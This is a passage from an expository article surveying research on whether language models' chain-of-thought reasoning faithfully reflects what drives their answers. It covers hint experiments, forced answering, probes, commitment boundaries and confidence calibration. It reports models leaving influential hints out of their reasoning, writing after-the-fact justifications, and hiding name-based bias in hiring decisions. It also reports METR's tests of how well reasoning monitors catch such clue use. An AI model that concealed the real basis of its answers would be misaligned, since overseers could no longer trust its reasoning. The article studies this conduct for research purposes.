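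Distinguishing incomplete accounts from false ones is still useful, because everything an incomplete account says can be true. A doctor who writes that a scan shows a shadow, but not that a colleague had suggested looking for one, has described the scan accurately but left out an influence. However, that account omits the information needed by someone who wants to know whether the colleague influenced the diagnosis.

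### Two routes from a hint to an answer

Causal mediation analysis separates a hint's direct effect on the answer from its effect through the reasoning. The researcher gives the model each version of the question with each version of the reasoning it has already written, and reads the probability of the hinted answer. The table below gives the probability of C in an invented example where the hint favours C.

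| | Reasoning written without the hint | Reasoning written with the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Question without the hint | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Question with the hint | 0.30 | 0.85 |

The direct effect is the change when the researcher adds the hint but keeps the old reasoning:

direct = 0.30 - 0.10 = 0.20

The indirect effect is the change when the researcher leaves the hint out but substitutes the new reasoning:

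indirect = 0.70 - 0.10 = 0.60

In this example, most of the hint's influence passes through the reasoning, even if the reasoning never mentions a professor. The two effects add up to 0.80, which is more than the total change of 0.75 (from 0.10 to 0.85), because they overlap. Once the new reasoning has raised the probability to 0.70, adding the hint raises it by only 0.15 more. Saying "80% of the effect is indirect" would therefore be misleading, and researchers usually report the two effects separately.

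Zaman and Srivastava measured the direct and indirect effects of hints that the reasoning didn't mention. With the professor hint, the indirect effect was distinguishable from zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions. The direct effect was larger for Gemma on two of the sets, while the indirect effect was larger for Llama 3 8B on two. The direct effect was generally larger for metadata hints, and the indirect effect for black squares. Zaman and Srivastava suggest that metadata reveals the answer, so the model only has to justify it, while the squares influence the model more subtly as it reasons.

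The reasoning could also work by making the other options less likely. For Qwen 3 32B, a larger reasoning model, the indirect effect of the metadata hint was negative. The reasoning Qwen wrote with the metadata in view made the hinted answer less likely when the metadata was absent, so the hint can't have worked by making the reasoning more persuasive.

An indirect effect can appear even when the reasoning is after-the-fact justification. Suppose the model chooses C as soon as it reads the hint, then writes an argument that played no part in that choice and ends with "so the answer is C". Given this text without the hint, the model will probably copy the conclusion and answer C, which would produce a large indirect effect. To rule out this explanation, the researcher has to check whether earlier parts of the reasoning, before the stated conclusion, also affect the answer.

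Zaman and Srivastava also examined the models with the logit lens, which converts activations from intermediate layers into scores for tokens. In reasoning that never mentioned the hint, words such as "professor" sometimes ranked among the top five candidates at these layers. They appeared near the word "answer", after contrasts such as "however", and at the start of numbered steps. So the hint was still active inside the model while it wrote, but as with a probe, this doesn't establish that the hint shaped the sentences that followed.

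### Hinted reasoning transplanted into an unhinted prompt

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, tested the reasoning sentence by sentence. They gave a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, trained to reason like DeepSeek R1, MMLU questions with a hint that a professor favoured a wrong answer. They asked each question 100 times with the hint and 100 times without, and selected 40 questions on which the model chose the hinted answer at least 10 percentage points more often with the hint. For each, they picked one chain of thought that led to the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

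They then removed the hint from the question, gave the model the first sentence of that reasoning and let it finish 100 times. They repeated this with the first two sentences, then the first three, adding one sentence each time. The share of hinted answers generally rose gradually as they included more of the reasoning, with no single sentence responsible for most of the increase. Although nothing in the new question favoured the wrong answer, the model often continued the argument towards it. This weakens the claim that only the closing statement of the answer had any effect.

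Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning". As a model reasons, it repeatedly chooses which fact to recall, how to phrase it, and whether to reconsider. The hint makes each choice slightly more likely to favour one option, and these small biases can add up. Suppose a chain of thought contains ten independent choices, and the model answers C if at least six of them favour C. If each choice favours C with probability 0.4, the model answers C about 17% of the time. If a hint raises that probability to 0.5, the model answers C about 38% of the time, although every step would look ordinary to a reader.

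Macar and colleagues picked chains that had ended in the hinted answer, and any chain that ends in C probably contains sentences that favour C. Transplanting a chain that reached the same wrong answer without a hint would presumably have raised the share of C answers too. The gradual rise therefore shows that the text makes the model more likely to give that answer, but not that the hint caused each step. Their comparison of hinted and unhinted reasoning is better evidence of the hint's effect on the reasoning. The word "Wait", which usually marks a second thought, appeared 30% less often with a hint.

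Macar and colleagues also applied the idea to hiring, where the prompt contains no planted answer. Qwen3 8B read the same CV under different names and decided whether to offer an interview. In its reasoning it might describe a candidate as overqualified, for example, but models almost never give ethnicity or gender as a reason. For eight prompts, they estimated how much of the difference in decisions between stereotypically Black female and White male names was associated with differences in what the model wrote. The average was 77.5%, and the relationship was statistically significant for five of the eight. The figure comes from a regression, not an intervention, and it would be too high if some of the sentences just announced the decision. Still, it suggests that an auditor could find signs of the bias by comparing many chains of thought, even though the bias isn't explicit in any single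 one.

### Clues that take some working out

A model can use the professor's opinion or the answer key without writing anything down, so there may be no practical reason for its reasoning to mention them. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tested whether this matters in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), using 131 clues, some of them much harder to use than the original hints. One clue was a programmer's note that gave the answer as 4,002 plus the length of a line of Latin placeholder text.

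METR used maths problems with whole-number answers, which are hard to guess, and kept only those that the model had failed in all ten attempts. If the model then answered correctly with a clue in the prompt, it had almost certainly used the clue. METR measured each clue's difficulty by having the model interpret it without reasoning. The three clues copied from Anthropic's experiments were trivial for every model tested.

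The results depended heavily on the definition of faithfulness. When faithfulness required mentioning the clue, the model wasn't reliably faithful, even if the clue was complex. METR therefore also used a looser standard, which a chain of thought meets if it either mentions the clue or shows every major step in working it out. A chain of thought that shows these steps passes even if it misstates their source, for example by claiming that the model saw the calculation in a dream. Of 21,272 runs with clues that required written reasoning, only three seemed to fail this standard.

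METR then tried to detect clue use from the reasoning by giving OpenAI's o3 the problem, the reasoning and the answer, but not the clue. o3 identified 99.3% of the runs that had used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of those that hadn't. It still caught 99% on average when the clues were trivial, although the reasoning often didn't mention them. When a model fails to solve a problem and then produces the right answer, the gap is visible in its reasoning even if it doesn't mention the clue.

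This is strong evidence that omissions needn't prevent monitoring, but the conditions were favourable. METR used an unnatural prompt to make the models rely on the clues, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet usually ignored them otherwise. The runs with clues also used problems the model couldn't solve, while those without clues used problems it could, so the detector may partly have recognised which problems were too hard. False alarms also matter more when the behaviour is rare. If 100 of 10,000 runs used a clue, these rates would produce about 99 correct alarms and 376 false ones.

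Nudged reasoning is probably harder to detect than the jump in METR's experiment, where the model has to give a number that its own work doesn't support. On a multiple-choice question, the model can write a plausible argument for a wrong option, and Macar and colleagues point out that there may be no single "lie" to find.

### Contradictory answers without a planted hint

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for omissions without planting hints. They asked 15 leading models of the time 4,834 pairs of opposite questions, where exactly one answer in each pair should be yes. For example, they asked whether the Ajay River, in India, is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, and whether Salar de Arizaro is south of the Ajay River.

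Gemini 2.5 Flash answered no to the first question 198 times out of 200, correctly reasoning that India is in the northern hemisphere. It also answered no to the second question 126 times out of 200, in one case arguing that "south of" has no practical meaning for places on different continents. Each argument looks passable alone, but Gemini applied different standards to the two questions without explaining why.

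To exclude ordinary mistakes, Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair only if the model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the errors followed a general bias towards yes or no on questions of that type. The share of pairs that met these criteria was 13.49% for GPT-4o mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek R1 and 0.04%, or two pairs, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a small reasoning budget. When they collected many more responses from the eight models with the lowest rates, an average of 76% of the counted pairs still met the criteria.

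These percentages aren't comparable with the mention rates from the hint experiments. R1 left out the hint in 61% of the cases where the hint had changed its answer. The 0.37% is a share of all pairs, and most pairs showed no sign of an influence for R1 to leave out. A low figure may therefore mean that a bias towards yes or no rarely decides a good model's answer, not that the model would mention the bias if it did.

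The cause of the contradictions is also uncertain. Arcuschin and colleagues suspect that the models lean towards an answer first and then justify it, and their probes could partly predict the bias from activations before the reasoning began. But they acknowledge that reversing a question may lead the model to recall different facts, in which case the reasoning would be a real attempt to answer, though an inconsistent one. The experiment shows that such contradictions can occur in ordinary use, when the prompt contains no hint such as a professor's opinion or a leaked answer key.

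### Whether the reasoning explains the answer

Barez and colleagues draw the strongest conclusion from such results, arguing that a chain of thought is neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability. They estimate that about a quarter of 1,000 recent papers on chain-of-thought reasoning present it as a way to make models interpretable. They worry most about medicine, law and self-driving vehicles, where a convincing explanation could hide the real basis for a decision.

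They argue that written reasoning leaves out more than hints. A model may reach an answer by several routes at once, but its text can describe only one at a time. The model can also correct an error without saying so. In one of their examples, a chain of thought gives the longest side of a triangle as 16 and later uses the correct value, 13, without comment, so a reader who followed the written steps would get a different answer than the model did.

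Their demanding standard for faithfulness requires the reasoning to follow correct procedure, affect the answer, and disclose all the relevant causes, though not describe every internal operation. Requiring correct procedure is questionable. If a model adds two numbers wrongly, writes down the faulty sum and answers from it, the text is an accurate account of bad reasoning. Calling it unfaithful would confuse reasoning well with reporting that reasoning truthfully.

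The experiments give different results on the remaining two requirements. Mediation and transplanted-reasoning experiments show that the text often affects the answer, which counts against the view that it is only decoration. The hint experiments show that the text often omits an important cause of the answer, and repeated sampling doesn't eliminate these omissions. Barez and colleagues are therefore right that a chain of thought can't serve as an explanation without further checks. Zaman and Srivastava accept that reasoning text is imperfect and also recommend causal tests, so the two groups disagree less about practice than their papers' titles suggest.

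METR's results apply to a different use, checking whether a model is planning sabotage. The written reasoning doesn't have to include every cause of the model's answer for this, provided that the planning is too complex for the model to do without writing it out. But an employer who wants to know whether a candidate's name affected a decision needs that particular cause to appear in the reasoning, and a name can influence a model without being mentioned as easily as a professor's opinion can. Changing the name, as in the loan example, is therefore a safer test.

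Explanations can be useful on average and still mislead in particular cases. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* reports a favourable overall result, but about 7% of the explanations from leading models, and about 15% from two small models, led all five of the models that used them for prediction to the wrong answer.

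## The probability of the final answer as reasoning proceeds

Researchers can plant a hint to test whether a model's reasoning mentions one known influence. They can also test whether the reasoning affects the answer by giving the model an ordinary question, cutting its chain of thought short and seeing what it would answer at that point.

This is forced answering. The model first answers the question normally, writing its full chain of thought and a final answer, say B. The researcher splits the chain into steps, usually sentences or paragraphs. They then give the model the question with none of the steps, followed by words that leave room only for an answer, such as "Therefore, the final answer is", and read the probability of B. They repeat this with the first step included, then the first two, and so on to the end. The resulting series of probabilities is the confidence trajectory:

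c(i) = P(final answer | question, steps 1 to i)

The "final answer" here is whatever the model chose after the full chain, right or wrong. These are two invented trajectories for questions with four options:

| Steps included | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of Australia | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Word problem | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.91 | 0.99 |

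The first trajectory is nearly flat. The model could have answered at once, so the five steps may only justify an answer it already had. In the second, the model starts no better than guessing, and the fourth step, perhaps the one that works out the total, makes the answer almost certain. This suggests the written steps helped the model reach the answer.

A model may be very likely to reach an answer even when the starting value is low. If resampling the full attempt at the word problem gives B 95 times out of 100, the model's overall probability of B, summed over chains, is about 0.95. The starting value is only 0.24 because forced answering measures the probability of B if the model has to answer at that point, before working anything out.

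### The truncation test

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, used an early form of this test. In their illustration, a model cut off after writing "5! = 1x2x3x4x5" answers 50 instead of 120. They tested a model with 175 billion parameters on eight sets of multiple-choice questions, collecting 100 chains of thought per question. The chains averaged only four sentences. After each cut, they recorded whether the model gave the same answer as after the full chain.

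On three sets of school science questions, the reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time. On AQuA, a set of algebra problems, the reasoning changed it more than 60% of the time, and the forced answer seldom matched the final one until the last two sentences of the reasoning.

Reasoning that changed answers didn't necessarily improve them. Answers depended on the reasoning more for LogiQA, a set of logic questions from a Chinese civil service exam, than for any other set except AQuA, but the reasoning raised accuracy by only one percentage point. Reasoning lowered accuracy on HellaSwag by almost five points, although answers depended on it more there than in four sets where it helped.

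Lanham and colleagues call reasoning "post-hoc" if the model produces it after the conclusion is settled. They treat this as a warning sign, but note that post-hoc reasoning can still be faithful.

### Reasoning that hides a cue and reasoning that admits it

In *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025) measured full trajectories for eight open models of three kinds. The instruction-tuned models had no special training in reasoning. The reasoning models, Qwen3 32B and QwQ 32B, learned to write long chains of thought through reinforcement learning. The distilled models learned by imitating text from a stronger reasoning model, DeepSeek R1. Most of the questions tested common sense or analytical skill, areas where earlier work had found little benefit from a chain of thought.

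Reasoning changed the distilled models' initial answer in 65% of cases, compared with 25% for the instruction-tuned models and 24% for the reasoning models. Consistent with this, the probability of the final answer stayed mostly flat for the instruction-tuned models, except on hard questions such as those in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science problems. It rose for the distilled models, often sharply and at the last step. Lewis-Lim and colleagues conclude that distilled models depend heavily on their reasoning.

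The 65% is probably too high as a measure of that dependence. On CommonsenseQA, which has five options per question, all three distilled models got 19% or 20% right without reasoning, as they would by guessing, and a random guess will differ from the final answer 80% of the time. The 32-billion-parameter distilled model, which scored 19%, may have known many of the answers but been unable to give them in a format that skipped its usual reasoning. Ignorance is an unlikely explanation because the same model scored 86% on a law school reading test, also without reasoning, and an instruction-tuned model of the same size from the related Qwen2.5 family scored 87% on CommonsenseQA.

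The reasoning models' 24% is an average, and the figure varies widely between tasks. On the analytical section of the law school test, reasoning raised QwQ's accuracy from 40% to 93%.

Lewis-Lim and colleagues added a cue to the question, either a professor's opinion or an answer in metadata, and examined the cases where the model switched to the suggested option. They expected the probability of that option to stay flat when the reasoning left out the cue, because the cue should already have settled the answer. But when a 7-billion-parameter distilled model left out the cue on CommonsenseQA, the probability often started low and rose as the reasoning went on. When QwQ wrote that it had used the cue on GPQA, the probability was high from the start and stayed there.

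In the first case, which resembles the nudged reasoning that Macar and colleagues described, the reasoning affects the answer but lacks explanatory faithfulness. In the second, the model might write that the metadata gives C and that it will therefore choose C. This reasoning has explanatory faithfulness because it is a true account of the influence, but it has little effect on the answer, since the model would have chosen C without writing it. A reader therefore can't tell from a trajectory whether the reasoning is honest about what influenced the answer.

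The evidence is stronger for QwQ than for the distilled model. QwQ could answer many questions well without reasoning, so its high starting probability probably reflects the cue. The distilled model's low starting probability may partly reflect its trouble answering without reasoning.

### What a reader can tell from the text

A model may have an answer long before its text gives any sign of it. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of predicting the final answers of DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b from part of the chain of thought: forced answering, a probe that combined the activations from all the tokens so far, and another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which saw only the text and could reply "N/A" if it didn't yet point to an answer. The questions came from a corrected version of MMLU and from GPQA-Diamond, a harder 198-question subset of GPQA.

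On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers predicted the final answer well from the beginning, and the reader became as accurate only later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three were much less accurate at first and improved together. Boppana and colleagues call reasoning performative if the model is already confident of its answer but keeps writing as though it were still working it out. For example, when R1 was asked what "New World Order" meant, the probe gave one option a probability above 90% from the first step. R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence stayed the same.

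To measure this, they compared how quickly the probe's and the reader's accuracy rose over the chain. For R1, the gap in information gained per step was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For gpt-oss-120b, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so the gap was smaller on the harder questions for both models but close to zero only for R1. These figures are differences between slopes, so a figure near zero means that the two accuracies rose at similar rates, not that they were equal. If the probe's accuracy rose from 50% to 90% while the reader's rose from 10% to 50%, the gap would be zero even with the probe always 40 points ahead.

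The reader's instructions also limited its predictions on easy questions, because it was told not to solve the question itself and to answer "N/A" unless the text leaned towards an option. Someone who knows what "New World Order" means could have predicted R1's answer before reading any of its reasoning. The experiment shows that the decision appeared late in the text, but it may have been easy to predict earlier.

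How much reasoning is performative depends on the model as well as the question. On MMLU, the probe for a distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model started near chance and improved mainly in the second half of the chain, while the probe for the full 671-billion-parameter R1 was accurate early on. A small model may need to work through the steps of a question that a large model answers from memory.

#### Backtracking and second thoughts

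A model's text is especially misleading when it says "Wait" or "let me reconsider" after its answer is already settled. Boppana and colleagues had Gemini mark every point where R1 backtracked, had a sudden realisation or reconsidered. In 215 of 522 MMLU chains, the probe's confidence in the final answer was at least 90% throughout. These chains contained 2.0 such points per 100 steps, compared with 4.5 in the others. For gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 5.3 and 9.6.

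According to the paper's abstract, these moments occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in the probe's confidence. That is too strong, since they were still about half as common in the consistently confident chains. Reconsidering an answer at 90% confidence may also be genuine, because a 10% chance of being wrong is a good reason to check.

On MMLU, R1 was about twice as likely to reconsider in the ten steps after a large change in the probe's confidence as in stretches without one. This didn't hold on GPQA-Diamond, and the results changed substantially with the length of the window and how big a change had to be to count as large. Reconsidering is therefore some evidence that the model was unsure at some point, but it doesn't reliably show when.

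### Answers decodable before any reasoning

In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) gave five instruction-tuned models, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, yes-or-no questions such as whether a sentence about sport was plausible. They trained a probe to predict the model's answer from its activations at the colon in "Let's think step by step:", the last token before the reasoning.

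The probe's AUC is the chance that it gives a randomly chosen "yes" case a higher score than a randomly chosen "no" case. Guessing gives 0.5. For every model, the AUC was at least 0.98 on anachronisms and on whether social behaviour was acceptable. On sport it ranged from 0.81 to 0.96. It was lowest on logical deduction, at 0.69 to 0.88, the task where written reasoning improved accuracy most.

To test whether the probe had found something that affects the answer, Cox and colleagues added its direction to the models' activations. This changed the answer more often than adding a random direction of the same size, and the reasoning sometimes changed to match the new answer. In one case, a model that had been reasoning correctly about sport wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. They added the direction at every token the model wrote, so they showed that it can influence the answer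 during the reasoning, but not that the activations before the reasoning had already determined the answer.

Another of their experiments suggests that a model can have an answer ready and still change it to follow a text that contradicts it. Replacing the chain of thought with "..." changed at most 20% of answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, so the models rarely needed the chain. But when the researchers replaced it with a chain that argued for the wrong answer, every model changed more than half of its answers on anachronisms, the task where reasoning helped accuracy least.

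*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) reports a less extreme case, in a model that answers forecasting questions. On 67% of test questions, the answer the model gave when forced to respond without reasoning matched the one it gave most often after reasoning normally. Reasoning mostly raised the probability of the leading candidate. It changed the answer on the other third of questions, but accuracy was only 1.9 percentage points higher with reasoning. Most of these changes must therefore have cancelled out or replaced one wrong answer with another.

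#### Sums that the models had not worked out in advance

Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026) found the opposite for arithmetic in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*. They set problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?", where the model has to work out that B is 5 before it can find A. All the values were single digits, and the researchers trained separate probes for each position in the text and each layer of the model.

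Before the reasoning began, the best probe could decode A from the activations of Qwen2.5 7B only 18% of the time. Once the model was writing out its working, accuracy rose to at least 97%. In eight other models, accuracy before the reasoning was between 18% and 26%. For B, which takes a single addition, the Qwen probe was right about half the time before the reasoning began, so the model may have done some of this easier step in advance.

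A failed probe doesn't prove that the information is absent, since the model might store it in a form that a simple classifier can't read. So Kudo and colleagues also used activation patching, replacing some of a model's activations with those from a run on a different problem. If the original answer is 6 and the other problem's answer is 7, a switch to 7 shows that the replaced activations affect the answer. Replacing activations in the written working often produced the other problem's answer, while replacing those in the question had little effect. The answer depended most on the latest equation containing the value the model needed.

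The two studies' results are compatible if they depend on whether the model can find the answer without writing anything. It can often judge at once whether a sentence contains an anachronism, but it seems to need the text to carry a result from one sum to the next. Kudo and colleagues conclude that the written steps faithfully reflect the computation. This is reasonable for the problems they studied, but they chose ones that should require written steps and gave the model three worked examples to copy. Their conclusion may not apply to a model's reasoning about a moral dilemma or a loan application.

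### The point after which later steps stop mattering

Even a model that needs to work out its answer may do so long before it stops writing. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) made three open reasoning models give an answer after every sentence they wrote on maths, logic and science problems. The model's confidence usually jumped at a single sentence. In reasoning chains from gpt-oss-20b, the largest increase was typically 4.6 times the second largest.

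They call this sentence the commitment boundary. It often came after 13–23% of the tokens for a Gemma 4 model, but after 43–68% for gpt-oss-20b. Averaging over many chains can hide such jumps. If each chain jumps from 0.2 to 1 at a different point, the average rises smoothly.

Scalena and colleagues then changed some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's solutions to competition maths problems. In one condition they kept only the text up to the boundary and altered numbers there. In the other they kept the whole chain and altered only numbers after the boundary. This is how often the model kept its original answer:

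| Share of numbers altered | Altered up to the boundary | Altered after the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The earlier text clearly mattered more, but the comparison favours that result because the model still had the intact derivation to rely on in the second condition. Even so, altering half of the later numbers changed 28% of the answers, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that the later steps have little or no influence.

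The researchers also excluded questions that the model answered correctly without reasoning, and chains that raised the probability of the correct answer by less than 0.5. These exclusions make sense for locating the jump, but because of them the study can't show how often chains of thought have one.

#### Checks that find nothing

Forced answering can locate the commitment boundary only after the chain is finished. Scalena and colleagues therefore trained probes to detect it from the activations while the model is still writing. Stopping the reasoning when a probe signalled the boundary saved up to 55% of the tokens with little loss of accuracy, but in some settings the probes signalled it too early in about a fifth of chains.

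High confidence partway through a chain doesn't always mean that the model has settled on an answer. Many of gpt-oss-20b's chains passed through other answers before reaching the final one, and the model had given these abandoned answers an average probability of 0.69. Boppana and colleagues describe a question about Python on which the probe reached 90% for an option that would have been right in Python 2. At step 38, R1 identified the question as being about Python 3 and changed its answer. Stopping the chain earlier would have suggested that R1 had settled on the wrong option.

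This affects how to interpret the text after the boundary, much of which is checking. If a check overturns the answer, the boundary will normally fall at the check or later. If a check finds no error, the check comes after the boundary, in the text that supposedly doesn't matter, although the model may have done the same work in both cases. Suppose a model's first answer is wrong in 10 of 100 chains and checking corrects five of them. The checks will appear useless in the other 95 chains, but checking has raised accuracy from 90% to 95%.

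Results from stopping early are consistent with this. When Boppana and colleagues stopped R1 as soon as the probe's confidence reached 95%, it generated 68% fewer tokens on MMLU and kept 97% of its original accuracy. The remaining text was unnecessary for most questions, but apparently not for all.

*Drop the Act* (2026) uses a stricter rule, which labels every step performative once a forced answer is correct. On multiple-choice questions, a lucky guess could trigger this rule. A model that guessed afresh among four options at each of five cuts would be right at least once 76% of the time. The paper describes the rule as a measure of "temporal faithfulness", meaning whether the model keeps writing after its answer is recoverable, and distinguishes this from whether the written premises support the answer and whether the steps caused it.

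Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026) place the turning point much later. In *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, they report that steps beyond 70–85% of the chain contribute little or even do harm. They introduced an error into one step, deleted everything after it, and measured how much the correct answer's lead in logits shrank. The turning point was the step where this did the most damage, so every later step did less by definition. On a set of logic problems, it was the last of 16 steps for two of the three models, so there were no later steps that could have contributed little.

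Ye and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't distinguish a step the model doesn't use from one that adds nothing because the earlier steps were enough. Their most striking result, which doesn't depend on where the turning point falls, came from Gemma 2 9B. It got 99% of the logic problems right, and on average the correct answer's lead grew by about half when the researchers corrupted and shortened the model's reasoning. The full chain seems to have lowered the model's confidence in an answer it could already give.

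### What forced answering leaves open

Cutting a chain short makes the model answer in the middle of its reasoning, which it rarely has to do. In Boppana and colleagues' tests of distilled models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, the accuracy of forced answers fell in the second half of the chain, while the probe's did not. They suggest that the models may have given answers that fitted the unfinished calculation. For example, a model might calculate that a shop sold 40 apples, and then subtract the 12 that customers returned. If it has to answer after the first step, it may choose 40, though it would never have stopped there by itself. This problem may also explain the distilled models' near-random answers on CommonsenseQA. A low forced probability can therefore understate what the model has already worked out.

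An early high probability shows that the model could answer without the rest of the reasoning, but the model may still be influenced by that reasoning when it is present. Someone who knows that 7 × 8 is 56 may still copy a wrong figure from their own notes, and the models that followed misleading chains about anachronisms behaved similarly. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) argues more generally that a transcript can't show whether the reasoning was necessary for the answer. To find out, a researcher has to change the reasoning and see what happens to the answer.

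One such test removes a single step and keeps the others. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) applied it to 16 leading models and found that most general-purpose models' answers stayed the same. With OpenAI's o4-mini, however, removing a step changed the answer 74–88% of the time on five of six tasks, which the paper describes as genuine step-by-step reasoning. One of those five tasks was to label short texts as positive or negative, where choosing at random would change the answer only half the time. Some of the changes may therefore have come from replies that no longer gave a usable label.

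A flat trajectory also doesn't show that the reasoning is false. In the example of Australia's capital, the model might write that Canberra was a compromise between Sydney and Melbourne. This would be true and useful to the reader, even if the model could have named Canberra without writing this first. A flat trajectory can't show whether the model's knowledge of the compromise played any part in its answer.

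A rising probability shows that the text contains something useful to the model, but the model may not be following the argument. In *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?* (Wang and Wei, 2026), models answered multiple-choice questions using chains of thought that they or other models had already written. In one setting, accuracy was 49.9% without a chain and 84.2% with one. It was still 83.5% when the researchers shuffled the sentences, and 69.6% when they shuffled all the words.

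Deleting sentences that announced the answer made almost no difference, so the models weren't just copying a stated conclusion. The benefit also came from something more specific than general information, since Wikipedia passages on the same topics hardly helped. Wang and Wei attribute most of the benefit to the words in the chain and to short phrases. Accuracy was already back up to 78.3% when they shuffled the text in blocks of three words.

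Like forced answering, these experiments tested how models use a finished chain of thought. The order of the steps may matter much more while a model is writing them. In Kudo and colleagues' problems, the model has to work out B before it can write the sum that gives A, even if another model could later find the answer in a shuffled copy of the reasoning.

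## Stated confidence, token probability and the choice not to answer

Forced answering uses the probability of an answer as a measure of how sure the model is. Chatbot users rarely see that probability, so they have to ask the model how sure it is, and it may reply "90%" or "fairly certain". This reply is the model's verbal confidence, while its token confidence is the probability it assigned to the answer it gave. Both should indicate how likely the answer is to be right, which researchers can check against the model's accuracy. They can also check whether the model acts on its confidence. For example, a model that answers medical questions should decline those it would probably get wrong.

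### Calibration and ranking

A model is well calibrated if it is right about 80% of the time when its confidence is 80%, and likewise at other levels. The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence and average the gap between confidence and accuracy over the bins:

ECE = sum over bins of (share of answers in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin - mean confidence in the bin|

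Suppose a model gives 100 answers with a confidence of 0.9 and gets 60 right, and gives another 100 with a confidence of 0.5 and gets 50 right. The calibration error is ½ × 0.30 + ½ × 0 = 0.15. Relabelling every 0.9 as 0.6 would reduce the error to zero, but the confidence would be no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The AUC, here the chance that a random right answer has a higher confidence than a random wrong one (counting ties as half), is only 0.55 before and after the relabelling.

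Choosing which questions to decline requires a good AUC, which recalibration can't provide. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (Grimbly, 2026) tested seven open models on the same multiple-choice questions in English and 16 African languages. The AUC of token confidence was 0.82 in English and 0.60 in the African languages, where the models also got far fewer questions right. To keep its error rate in an African language as low as in English, a model could answer, on average, only the 7.6% of questions it was most confident about. Recalibrating the confidence for each language reduced the ECE but left this share unchanged, because it kept the answers in the same order of confidence.

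Temperature scaling, the most common method of recalibration, divides the logits by a temperature, the same operation that makes a model's output more or less random. Researchers find the temperature that gives the lowest ECE on one set of questions and use it to adjust the probabilities on another. The most likely answer stays the same, but its probability changes.

### GPT-4o with an option to decline

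Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) studied the choice not to answer in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. They took questions from SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, and had another model write the wrong options. One question is who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, with the options Linus Pauling, Michael Sugeno, Kazuo Tanaka and "Golden Gate". They ran the experiment in four phases and in each told the model to reply with a single number.

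In the first phase, the model had to choose one of the four options, and the researchers recorded the probability of the option number it chose. They then showed the model the question again with its answer and asked it to rate the answer on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". GPT-4o chose the right option on 63.7% of 1,000 questions.

Its raw probabilities were much too high. On a separate set of 1,000 questions, the best scaling temperature was 4.1, which lowers a probability of 0.99 to 0.57 and 0.9999 to 0.80 if the other three options are equally likely. DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter model needed a temperature of 29.3. It often wrote at length despite the instruction to give only a number, so it may already have reached an answer in that text before writing the number. In that case, the number would have a probability near 1, as any answer does at the end of a chain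 of thought.

In the second phase, the researchers added a fifth option that let the model decline to answer. They told it that some questions might have no correct option and that "It's better to be safe than sorry", although every question did have a right answer. GPT-4o declined 56.6% of the questions, answered 30.0% correctly and got 13.4% wrong. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose only from 63.7% to 69.1%, while its number of right answers fell from 637 to 300. It was therefore only slightly better at choosing which questions to decline than if it had chosen at random.

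Its choices were more closely related to its confidence. Kumaran and colleagues fitted a curve that predicts the chance of declining from the scaled token confidence in the first phase, C:

P(decline) = 1 / (1 + e^((C - 0.77) / 0.20))

GPT-4o had an even chance of declining to answer when its confidence was about 77%. The chance of declining fell gradually, from 73% at a confidence of 57% to 27% at a confidence of 97%. The exact even point is doubtful, because the 77% comes from a statistical model that also included question difficulty, while the published coefficients for confidence alone give about 56%. If the other options are equally likely, either figure corresponds to a raw probability of roughly 0.99 or more, so someone who saw only the raw probabilities would have thought GPT-4o almost certain of answers it had an even chance of withholding.

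The researchers also measured three other possible explanations: how often GPT-4o got each question right over 20 runs, how closely Wikipedia articles matched the question, and the question's topic. Confidence had about ten times the effect of any of these.

The other models differed widely in how often they declined to answer. Gemma 3 27B declined 27% of the questions, an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model 44%, and DeepSeek 82%, although their accuracy in the first phase was between 55% and 68%. Llama 3.1 70B declined only 4%, so the researchers left it out of the analysis.

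### Steering Gemma towards declining

Confidence could predict declining to answer without causing it, so the third phase used activation steering to test for causation. The researchers used Gemma for this phase because OpenAI doesn't give outsiders access to GPT-4o's activations.

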